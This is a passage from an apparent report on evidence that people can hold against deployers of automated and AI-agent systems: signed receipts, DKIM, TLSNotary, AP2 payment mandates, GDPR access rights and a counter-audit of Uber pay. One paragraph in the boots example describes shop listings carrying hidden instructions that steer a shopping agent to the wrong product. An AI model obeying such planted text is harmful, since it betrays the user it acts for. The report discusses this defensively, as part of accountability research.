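Sello signs with Ed25519 and encrypts with X25519, and both use the 256-bit elliptic curves that December's cryptographic news put in doubt. Services could re-sign old receipts with a newer method, but re-encrypting them would not protect any copies already made from the public log. Anyone who breaks the encryption can read every receipt in those copies.

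Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems on four properties: the service signs the receipt, only the user can read it, a public log stores it, and the user can find it there. Only Sello has all four, but Figuera chose these properties to define Sello. The scoring is also harsh on Signet, which gets a "no" for service-side signing in the table, although Figuera writes that its servers sign replies with their own keys. Still, the other systems generally lack service-side signing. The agent's platform signs in Agent Receipts, and a gateway under the operator's control signs in AgentROA. Pipelock signs from a program that runs beside the agent, and its developers list an independent witness only as a future plan.

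### Right to History: the owner's own machine

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. PunkGo, the prototype, puts a small trusted program between the agent and the record. The program checks each action against the agent's permissions and adds it to a local Merkle tree. This takes about 1.3 milliseconds per action, and the program handles around 400 actions a second, which is more than enough for one person's agents. When Zhang changed a stored event without going through the program, the check against the tree's earlier root failed, which exposed the change.

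PunkGo can log a change to a local file, which Sello would miss because no outside service would see it. But PunkGo relies on the agent's own reports, so if the agent claims to have run a command, the program checks that the claim is in the right format, not that the command ran. In Zhang's tests, it also wrote no entry for the five forbidden actions it blocked, so an owner reading the log would not learn that the agent had tried them.

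The larger weakness is that the owner could alter the log before showing it to someone else. Zhang's guarantees exclude anyone with full administrative control of the computer, who could rewrite the log and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that is normally the owner, so a shop could fairly object that the owner had done this. The owner could answer the objection by sending the tree's root to an outsider each day, but PunkGo does not yet do so.

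### Tools that already exist

#### Email signatures

Most people already have receipts from companies in their inboxes. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server hashes a message's body and some of its headers, such as the sender and subject, and signs them with a private key. The recipient's server gets the public key from DNS to check the signature. Engineers designed DKIM to catch forged senders, but the signature stays in the message after the check. When a platform emails a driver a suspension notice, the driver therefore normally has a signed copy, but a notice inside the app has no such signature.

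A valid signature shows that a server with the domain's key sent this text. ProPublica journalists relied on this to check emails attributed to Marc Kasowitz, a lawyer for Donald Trump. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that a failed check does not show tampering, because some mail servers add or remove a few spaces in transit. Old emails fail more often, partly because companies replace their keys and take the old ones down. A screenshot or an ordinary forward loses the signature, so the driver should download the original message and save and timestamp the public key with it.

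Willison, in *Ok Google*, describes a proposal by the cryptographer Matthew Green that mail providers should replace their keys often and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge old emails, so victims of a leak could plausibly deny theirs. An email that the driver had timestamped before the provider published the key would still be good evidence, because only the provider could have signed it then.

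Some DKIM keys are already useless as proof of which domain sent an email. The blogger robin (2026), in *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, scanned the DKIM keys of the million most popular domains and found 96 domains still using keys generated by software with a bug that lasted from 2006 to 2008. The bug left so few possible keys that anyone can try them all and forge those domains' mail. Another 18 keys were private keys that their owners had published by mistake.

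Keys of 1,024 bits are a wider worry because early DKIM users relied heavily on them, along with 2,048-bit keys, according to *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025). In September 2026 researchers forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures with 1,380 core-years of computing. But Schneier (2026) points out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the method works only on signatures without padding, the fixed formatting that signers normally add, and DKIM uses padding. In November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computing needed to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A driver who depends on an email should therefore look up the length of the sender's key.

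DKIM is by far the most widely used of these tools, and Gmail and Yahoo have required it of bulk senders since 2024. Many organisations still set up email authentication badly. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found faults at 766 of 915 vital operators in Chile (84%), though the count includes faults in two related standards, so the share with broken DKIM is unknown. A successor, DKIM2, would let each domain that handles a message sign for it. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) was still a draft in August 2026.

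#### Web sessions and archives

A saved web page has no comparable signature. HTTPS protects the connection with keys that the browser and the server share, so the user could have faked any part of the server's reply. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol that doesn't need the website's cooperation, prevents this by splitting the browser's keys between the user and a notary, so that neither can fake the reply alone. The two run the connection jointly, using a technique that lets them compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The notary signs a commitment to the session without seeing the page, and the user can later reveal just the fare and keep the rest hidden.

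A TLSNotary proof shows that the server for a particular domain sent a particular text in a particular session. The proof is unreliable if the user and the notary collude, so a deployer has reason to reject a notary that the user runs or pays. Phone apps are harder to cover than websites, because many refuse connections that another program has intercepted. TLSNotary is still mainly a tool for developers, many of them in cryptocurrency, and no major browser includes it.

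A web archive is a simpler source of evidence. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion pages and lets anyone request a copy of a public page. The copy shows what the site sent the archive at that time, so it can document a returns policy. It can't document a driver's earnings page, which requires a login, and a personalised price may differ from the one sent to the archive. Site owners can also block archives. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two automated programs that announced themselves, a simple web client and a full browser, both failed to read the home page at 105 of 555 merchants' sites (18.9%). An archive that identifies itself may meet similar barriers.

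#### Signed photographs and Content Credentials

Capture apps such as ProofMode and eyeWitness to Atrocities record the time, the location and a hash of each photo as the user takes it. ProofMode signs the result on the phone. The record shows that the app captured the image, which is useful for physical evidence such as a cyclist's bent wheel. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since anyone can photograph a screen that displays a fake offer. Someone who has modified their phone can also feed the app a false location. Few people use these apps outside human rights work, journalism and insurance.

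C2PA is a technical standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. It defines how to attach a signed list of statements to a media file, such as which camera or AI tool made the file and how it was later edited. These lists are known to the public as Content Credentials. A valid credential shows that the signer made those statements about the file, but not that they are true. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken.

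More often, the credential is lost. A screenshot does not copy it, and many social networks and messaging apps strip it when they compress a picture, so a missing credential proves nothing. More image-making tools now support credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach them to photos by default, Leica and Sony sell cameras that can do so, and OpenAI and Adobe add them to AI-generated images. Credentials could help someone show that a picture a deployer sent them came from an AI tool, provided they kept the original file, but would not help with a screenshot of a chat or a fare.

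### The wrong boots

Suppose the user asked the agent for waterproof walking boots in size 42, for up to £120, with free returns. The boots that arrive are not waterproof, and the shop refuses to take them back. The user insists that the request included "waterproof". The operator's log shows a request without the word. The shop replies that its page described the boots correctly and that the agent ordered that model.

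Payment companies have begun to prepare for such disputes. The best-developed scheme is AP2, which Google launched in 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* describes the current version, in which the shop signs the checkout, meaning the items and terms it is offering. The user can either review and sign that checkout or sign a set of conditions in advance, in which case the agent later signs a purchase that has to meet them. The shop and the payment processor each return a receipt. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that, in a common shopping format that uses AP2, the approval also contains the shop's signature, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different offer.

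| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's timestamped copy of the chat | The copy predates the dispute | Whether the agent received that text |
| Operator's signed log | What the operator recorded when it signed | Whether it left out "waterproof" |
| PunkGo log on the user's computer | What the agent reported doing, if the user is honest | Whether the user rewrote it |
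| Conditions the user signed | What the user authorised | What the user had said in the chat |
| Checkout the shop signed | The model, price and terms on offer | Whether they matched the request |
| Sello receipt from the shop | When the agent ordered, and whether a copy of the order is genuine | What the order contained, if nobody has a copy |
| Shop's confirmation email, with DKIM | The item and price the shop confirmed | Who made the mistake |
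| Payment processor's record | The amount, the payee and the time | Which item the money was for |
| Witness's copy of the product page | What the shop showed the witness | What it showed the agent |
| Signed photo of the boots | What the camera saw | Whether those boots came in the shop's parcel |

The signed checkout and the confirmation email largely establish whether the shop was at fault. If both list the model that arrived, the shop supplied what the agent ordered. If they list a waterproof model, the shop sent the wrong boots, and a photo of the label helps to show this. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that the AP2 protocol does not specify whether the product on offer matches the one delivered.

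The user and the operator still disagree about the request. The signed conditions would settle the dispute in the user's favour if they included "waterproof". But under AP2 the agent drafts the conditions and the user approves them on a trusted screen. If the agent dropped the word and the user didn't notice, the user's signature supports the operator's account.

The shop could also have caused the error. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), shops control the free text in the listings that the agent reads. Hidden instructions in a listing could steer the agent towards the wrong boots, and every signature would still be valid. The most useful evidence would be an exact copy of what the agent read, which the operator is most likely to have. In cryptocurrency payments, according to *Signed but Unbound* (2026), the wallet's signature does not cover the signed cart,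 so it does not show what the money was for.

The user could have avoided the argument about the request if the operator had sent back a signed copy when it arrived. Ordinary email can do much of this today. If the agent emails the user a summary of the request before it buys anything, the message normally has a DKIM signature from the operator's domain. The user can object if the summary omits "waterproof", and otherwise has a message that contradicts the operator's log.

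Online shops seem some way from providing better evidence before a sale. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also assessed four large merchants in detail and found no signed offer from any of them before the point of purchase. The agent's own record was the only evidence for the terms it could establish. The test covered one visit to each merchant and stopped before the checkout, so a completed purchase might have left more evidence.

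Even where shops adopt AP2, the user may not hold the evidence. The specification lists the agent, the shop, the payment processor, the card network and the provider of the payment credentials as parties that may be able to supply the signed documents in a dispute, but it does not list the user. It also does not define how long anyone must keep the documents or how to retrieve them. Unless the agent passes on copies, the user has to ask the operator or the shop for them.

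## The data a deployer must hand over

People who kept no record of their own can still demand a copy of the deployer's. The main tool in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers ordinary software as well as AI, so people can request their data without showing that an algorithm was involved.

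### How an access request works

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. A driver can ask in an email or a support chat, and doesn't have to cite the law or give a reason. The platform may check the driver's identity but normally can't charge. It has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex, provided it tells the driver about the delay within the first month.

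Personal data means any information that relates to an identifiable person, including trip times, fees, ratings, scores and opinions. In *Nowak* (2017) the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the GDPR is final, held that an examiner's comments on a script were the candidate's personal data. A fraud reviewer's notes about a driver should count for the same reason. Legal advice about the driver's case probably doesn't count, because in *YS and Others* (2014) the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data.

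In 2023 the court made the right more useful for gathering evidence. It held in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF* that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can mean supplying database extracts if the data would make no sense without them. In *Pankki S*, a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at their records, and the court held that the bank had to disclose when and why staff had consulted the data, though not usually the employees' names. A driver could use this ruling to test a platform's claim that a person reviewed a suspension. The claim is hard to believe if nobody opened the driver's file between the fraud alert and the notice.

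An access request covers only data that still exists. Under Article 18, people can ask an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete, if they need the data for a legal claim. A suspended driver is better off asking for this at once, because routine deletion could remove the matching logs before the organisation's month to respond is up.

Article 20, on *data portability*, lets people get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided to a service, or have the service send it straight to another organisation where that is technically feasible. EU regulators read "provided" to include data the service observed, such as a GPS trail, but not data it inferred, such as a fraud score. The article applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. A union could use it to collect the same tables from many drivers, but those tables would leave out the platform's judgements.

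The right to access belongs to the individual, so a union that wants data on 500 drivers needs each of them to authorise it. A union or non-profit with that authorisation can send the request on a driver's behalf, though the platform may ask for proof. Article 80 also lets non-profits take complaints to a regulator or a court for a person.

Third parties get the least data. A cyclist hit by an Uber car can ask for anything Uber holds about them, such as an incident report. The car's location history is personal data about the driver, so the cyclist has no right to it under Article 15 and usually needs a court order to get it.

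### What the deployer may withhold

The copy must not harm the rights of other people, who may include passengers and, for trade secrets, the platform itself. Under a GDPR recital, protecting those rights should not lead the platform to withhold everything. It can often remove the sensitive part, for example by giving the driver each rating without the passenger's name. National laws add exemptions, such as the UK's for confidential legal advice. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law also states that an organisation has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search. When a driver's data is spread over dozens of internal systems, the driver and the platform may disagree about which systems a reasonable search would cover.

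An organisation can refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Article 12(5) gives repetition as the typical example and requires the organisation to prove that a request qualifies. Much of the current political dispute is about this clause.

### Explaining an automated decision

A table of data may not explain why the software suspended an account. If software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

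The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to Uber and Ola in April 2023. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated systems. In a related case, four drivers contested suspensions for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the result.

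In October 2023, after an earlier ruling against Uber, a lower court in Amsterdam found that the company had still not properly explained its automated decisions about two drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which of their data the software had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result could be. For example, a platform might tell a driver that the system would not have suspended their account if their cancellation rate had been 5% instead of 12%.

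The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court handling the dispute. That body then weighs, case by case, the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The customer may still never see the information, but the company no longer decides alone what counts as a trade secret.

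These explanation rights apply mainly when software made the decision alone, so a deployer can try to avoid them by adding a person to the process. The Amsterdam court rejected reviews that were only symbolic. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", even if the lender formally decides. A genuine but hurried human review would be harder to challenge.

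Newer EU laws also cover decisions that software supports but does not make. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 entitles people who work through platforms to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. A platform that suspends an account or refuses a payment must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Workers can also take their ratings and other work data with them.

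EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country has missed that date, workers there generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. The directive does not apply in the UK.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people harmed by a decision that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas the act lists, such as employment or credit. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Its starting date is disputable because the AI omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different part of the act, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. A deployer can argue that no listed system counts as high-risk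 before December 2027. Anyone planning a claim is safer assuming the later date and relying on the GDPR until then.

### Asking for data to use as evidence

Most people who request data in a dispute want evidence, which companies have long argued is a misuse of data protection law. When the Uber and Ola drivers requested their data with a union's support, the platforms objected that the real aim was to gather evidence about employment status. The Amsterdam District Court rejected the objection in 2021, holding that the requests did not become abusive because the drivers had another use for the data.

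The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *FT v DW* (C-307/22, October 2023). A dental patient in Germany suspected mistakes in their treatment and asked for the records, but the dentist wanted the patient to pay for the copy. The court held that the first copy is free and that patients do not have to give reasons, even if they want the records for a purpose unrelated to data protection, such as a negligence claim.

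*Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24, 19 March 2026) concerned an Austrian who subscribed to an optician's newsletter and made an access request two weeks later, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. The shop refused, arguing that the person was known for doing this to obtain compensation. The court held that even a first request can be excessive if the person's behaviour shows an abusive purpose. Relevant signs include how soon the request followed the sign-up, and public evidence that the person systematically makes requests to many companies to claim damages.

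The court set a high threshold and left the burden of proof with the organisation. It also confirmed that a person can claim compensation when an organisation wrongly refuses access, unless the person's own conduct was the real cause of the loss.

There is some tension between the two rulings. According to Inside Privacy, requesting data for a purpose other than learning about the processing and protecting one's GDPR rights may point to abuse. A platform's lawyers could quote this against a driver in a pay dispute, but the facts are very different. The newsletter subscriber may have handed over data only to create a claim, whereas a driver gave Uber data to work, and the pay dispute exists whether or not the driver asks for the file. Under current case law, the driver should win that argument.

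### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law on this point as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part is already law, but the data protection part is still a proposal (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

The Commission's version of Article 12(5) would let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when someone abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also lower the standard of proof for showing that a request is excessive. An accompanying recital would treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

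One argument for the change is cost. A request is free for the person, but the organisation may have to search many systems and remove other people's data from the results. The Commission estimates that the whole package, of which this clause is a small part, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The other argument is misuse. The German Property Federation, which represents landlords, complained that people use access requests to pursue unrelated claims such as rent reductions. Organisations can also object that requests let one side in a dispute obtain documents without the limits on relevance and cost that a court would impose. *Brillen Rottler* shows that some requests look like attempts to extract money.

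René Mahieu, who has studied the right of access, answers these arguments in *The Ominous Omnibus* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Organisations can already refuse abusive requests, such as those meant for blackmail or only to disrupt. The new clause adds nothing if it merely repeats this, and it reverses the Court of Justice's case law if it treats every purpose other than data protection as abusive. Mahieu cites the Uber drivers, and women in Slovakia who sought their medical files because they believed that hospital staff had sterilised them without consent.

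Mahieu also doubts that a test of motive can work, because an organisation cannot know why someone is asking and anyone can claim that their purpose is data protection. Some requests have to be broad because people cannot name data they don't know exists. Facebook told the privacy campaigner Max Schrems that his request for all his data was excessive and that its download tool provided everything relevant, but the Austrian Supreme Court disagreed.

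Mahieu's argument about motive has a weakness, because the clause would do less damage than Mahieu fears if people can escape the test by stating the right purpose. But a union campaign is public, and a driver already suing for unpaid wages cannot plausibly claim another purpose, so the test would mostly catch people who are openly in a dispute. *Brillen Rottler*, decided after Mahieu wrote, strengthens the rest of the reply because it already protects companies from people who make requests only to claim compensation.

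Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded employers would have more grounds to resist and workers might need legal help just to obtain their own data. Their conclusions rely on their own judgement of how courts would apply a new clause, and a trade union body has an interest in the answer. Still, a deployer would only have to delay a request until the worker's savings or a limitation period ran out. EDRi also warns in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests on vague claims of abuse.

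#### The governments' version

National governments in the Council of the EU have moved away from the Commission's wording. The Council's February 2026 draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, replaces the recital's reference to other purposes with an "abusive intention" that the organisation must demonstrate. Its examples include provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Neither example covers a driver who wants evidence of unpaid wages.

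The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft from June, would also apply the idea of excessive requests to complaints to data protection regulators. Repeated complaints would not automatically be excessive, but they could indicate abusive intent. This matters because a complaint to the regulator is the usual free remedy when a company refuses access.

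The June draft also keeps a change to Article 22. If a company claims that an automated decision was necessary for a contract, it would no longer count against the company that a human could have made the decision. The trade union researchers argue that this would help Uber defend automatic suspensions for fraud.

Ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate, its position for negotiations, on 21 October 2026 after further changes to the June text. The mandate is document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The February and June drafts show which way the governments were moving, but the Council negotiates from the October text, and its wording on access may differ. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the mandate keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission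 had wanted to narrow. That protects access indirectly, because Article 15 gives people no right to information that the law does not class as personal data.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The mandate does not change anyone's rights yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can begin, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. That date may slip because a split in the EPP, the largest group, has paused Parliament's internal negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until a final law applies, organisations must answer requests under the current rules.

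### Rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal right of access to personal data. The closest equivalent is California's consumer privacy law, which has covered workers and job applicants since 2023. Companies above certain size thresholds must normally answer a request within 45 days, and they can extend that by another 45.

Rules that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 add a right to information about automated decisions on matters such as jobs, pay, loans and housing. If a person asks, a business must explain why it used the technology, how the technology's logic worked and what outcome it produced for them. The rules cover contract work as well as employment, so they could apply to a ride-hailing platform. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

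California's rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a reviewer understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam court asked much the same question about Uber's staff. California lets companies keep more secret, because a business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without the case-by-case review that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires.

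A separate set of California employment rules, in force since October 2025, requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The EU AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. The longer period matters because a worker can request only data the employer still has.

The oldest American right to such data comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Companies that collect or assess information about people and sell reports to lenders, landlords or employers must show people their files on request and investigate errors. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report has to give them a copy first.

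In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose AI helps employers rank candidates. They argue that Eightfold should have to follow the same rules as a credit bureau because it scores applicants from zero to five and compiles reports on them. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses data from candidates and its customers.

Even if the applicants win, some rejected candidates might not get their scores. The act exempts credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors" from the general right to see a file, and Eightfold's score could fall under that exemption. The employer's duty to hand over the report before rejecting someone may be more useful, since it covers whatever Eightfold sent, including a score. The act would not help a driver whom Uber suspended using its own data, because the act excludes information about a company's own dealings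 with the person.

| Right | Who can use it | What they can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Anyone whose data the organisation holds | A copy of the data, and the logic of fully automated decisions | 2018 |
| GDPR Article 20 | People who provided data by consent or under a contract | That data in machine-readable form, without inferred scores | 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through platforms in the EU | Reasons for decisions, a review and portable ratings | National laws, due by 2 December 2026 |
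| AI Act Article 86 | People harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputed, 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| California's automated decision rules | Californians, including workers and contractors | The purpose, logic and outcome, without trade secrets | 1 January 2027 for existing systems |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | People on whom a reporting company keeps a file | The file, usually without scores | 1970s |

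### What happens when people ask

Few people use these rights, and not all who do get an answer. The researcher Perrig told ten couriers about the right of access. Six made a request, and four of them received their data and shared it with Perrig. The other two provided nothing that Perrig could use. Ten couriers are too few to give a reliable rate, and these ten had more help than most because they were in contact with a researcher. Anyone who hopes to pool workers' data has to plan for some workers never making a request and others making one but providing no usable data. The workers who remain may differ from those who drop out.

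In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against Uber, after more than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group. The authority supervises Uber across the EU because the company's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had made access requests unnecessarily difficult by placing the form deep inside the app and sending back poorly organised data. Uber had also failed to tell drivers clearly how long it kept their data.

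In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and could permanently close their accounts if ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had not properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that its three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved.

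The drivers' complaints started this case, but it has not been established that data they had kept or obtained served as evidence for the fine. A suspension notice can show that an account was closed without warning, but not whether anyone at Uber reviewed the case first. The authority could investigate that directly because it has the power to demand internal documents and enter a company's premises. The fine is therefore good evidence that organised complaints can prompt a regulator to inspect a deployer's systems, and weaker evidence for the value of the drivers' data.

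### Whether an obtained copy is independent

The data a deployer hands over comes from the same database as its own evidence. If Uber's system recorded the wrong fee for a trip, the export will repeat the mistake, so a match between the export and Uber's evidence doesn't show that the fee is right. A driver's screenshot is a separate source, so if it and the export both show £12, that is some evidence that Uber recorded the fee correctly.

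The deployer also controls what goes into the export. Leaving out a table is less risky for the deployer than falsifying a figure, because few drivers would know the table exists, whereas a payslip or bank statement may contradict a false figure. The law provides some deterrent, since breaches of access rights can lead to GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK it is also a crime to alter, erase or conceal data to keep it from someone who has requested it.

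Once a deployer has handed over a copy of its data, it cannot easily change its figures. If Uber sends a table that gives a fee as £12, it cannot later produce one in court that gives £10.50 without explaining the change. The copy is most persuasive where it counts against the company, which has little reason to invent data against itself. Oxford researchers studied Uber drivers' pay using the company's own files, so Uber could dispute their method but would find it harder to dispute the trip times.

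To use the export as a check on Uber, the driver has to show that the file is the one Uber sent. Exports are often unsigned spreadsheets that anyone can edit. The driver should timestamp the whole export on the day it arrives, before opening any file in a program that might re-save it. It also helps to email the export's hash to Uber and ask it to report any mismatch with what it sent. If Uber does not object, it will find it awkward to claim a year later that the driver changed the figures.

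A driver can check whether the platform has changed its records by requesting the data again, for example six months later. Any trip that appears in both exports should have the same fee, time and distance. A difference may have an innocent cause, such as a correction or a refund, but the platform has to explain it. The driver should leave a reasonable interval between requests, because a platform can refuse ones that are repeated too often. If the Digital Omnibus makes refusals easier, this check may be one of the first things drivers lose.

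## Counter-audits from pooled records

A driver with a full export and timestamped screenshots can show what Uber paid for each trip. The same files rarely show that the software pays drivers less than it used to, or pays one driver less than another. If the driver earned £2 an hour less in March than in February, the cause could be the software, roadworks, a quiet weekend or a run of short trips, and no column in the file separates the software's effect from the others.

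In a *counter-audit*, affected parties, or people working for them, test a deployer's system using records the deployer does not control. Most counter-audits pool many people's records. Two drivers who waited near the same station can compare the offers they received. Across hundreds of drivers, good and bad weeks tend to cancel out, which makes a lasting change in pay easier to see. If the company publishes an average, outsiders can calculate their own from the pooled records and see how widely the individual figures vary.

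Some policy specialists also want such data. For *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 policy specialists in the United States and held workshops with 14 gig workers. Both groups wanted to understand pay practices and unpaid working time.

### How records get into the pool

Access requests give the most detail, because the reply comes from the deployer's internal systems and can include fields that the app never shows. But they are slow, and an organiser needs each person's authority to make them. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, has called for collective data rights for platform workers.

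A worker can also download their account history, or log in through an intermediary that copies it. This takes minutes, and the intermediary can fetch new records every day. The pool then contains only what the platform makes available to account holders, and the platform can change that or block the intermediary.

People can take screenshots without a legal right to the data or a connection to the account. Screenshots can capture an offer that disappears after 15 seconds and may never appear in an export. In a staged test, volunteers do the same thing at the same time and record what they see, so any differences should come from how the system treats them.

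| Method | Who produces the data | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access request | The deployer's internal systems | Long histories and hidden fields | Slow, and the deployer chooses the contents |
| Account export or app connection | The deployer's account system | Histories from many people with little effort | The platform can change the fields or cut access |
| Screenshots and staged tests | The participants | What people saw on the screen | Laborious, and easier to forge |

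### The Oxford study of Uber

The study by Binns and colleagues at Oxford was the first large counter-audit to use access requests. In it, 258 UK drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange in writing to make the requests and receive the replies for them. Fifteen drivers then helped the researchers choose what to measure. Several doubted that Uber still took only 25% of each fare. One had asked a passenger about the fare and learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

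To calculate Uber's cut, the researchers needed the passenger's fare and the driver's payment for the same trip. Uber's export listed these in separate tables with no trip number to link them, so the researchers matched them by time. For example, if one table showed a £20 fare at 18:42 and the other a £14 payment at 18:42, the two probably belonged to the same trip, which would make Uber's cut 30%.

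The older data contained a check on this method. Until February 2022, the payments table also listed a commission charge when each trip took place, and the charge always matched Uber's official rate at the time. The researchers left out reimbursed costs, such as London's congestion charge, because they could not link them to particular trips.

#### Hourly pay

Drivers averaged £29.46 an hour from 2020 to 2024 under Uber's definition of working time, but £15.98 under the employment tribunal's definition, which includes time spent waiting for a request. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

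The researchers then adjusted for inflation and compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Hourly pay fell by 3% on Uber's definition, from £37.01 to £35.91, and by 14% on the tribunal's, from £22.20 to £19.06. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from extra waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

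#### How a stable average can hide a change

Uber has said that its cut remained stable, but the pooled records support this only on average. Drivers' mean share stayed at 75% after dynamic pricing began, while the median fell to 71% and only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more. On some trips, the driver received more than the passenger paid.

Five invented trips show how the mean can stay the same while the driver loses:

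| Fare | Fee at a flat 75% | New share | New fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £3.00 | 100% | £4.00 |
| £10 | £7.50 | 71% | £7.10 |
| £20 | £15.00 | 71% | £14.20 |
| £30 | £22.50 | 68% | £20.40 |
| £40 | £30.00 | 65% | £26.00 |
| **£104** | **£78.00** | **Mean 75%, median 71%** | **£71.70** |

The driver earns £6.30 less for the same work, and the platform's takings rise 24%, from £26.00 to £32.30. The mean share doesn't show this because it weights the £4 trip and the £40 trip equally. The platform takes a smaller share of the cheapest fare and a larger share of the expensive ones.

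Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares, and drivers earned less per minute on them. They also calculated that Uber's surplus, which is what it keeps from fares after paying the driver, rose by 38% for each hour a driver spends on trips, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The surplus is not profit, because Uber also pays for staff, offices and computing.

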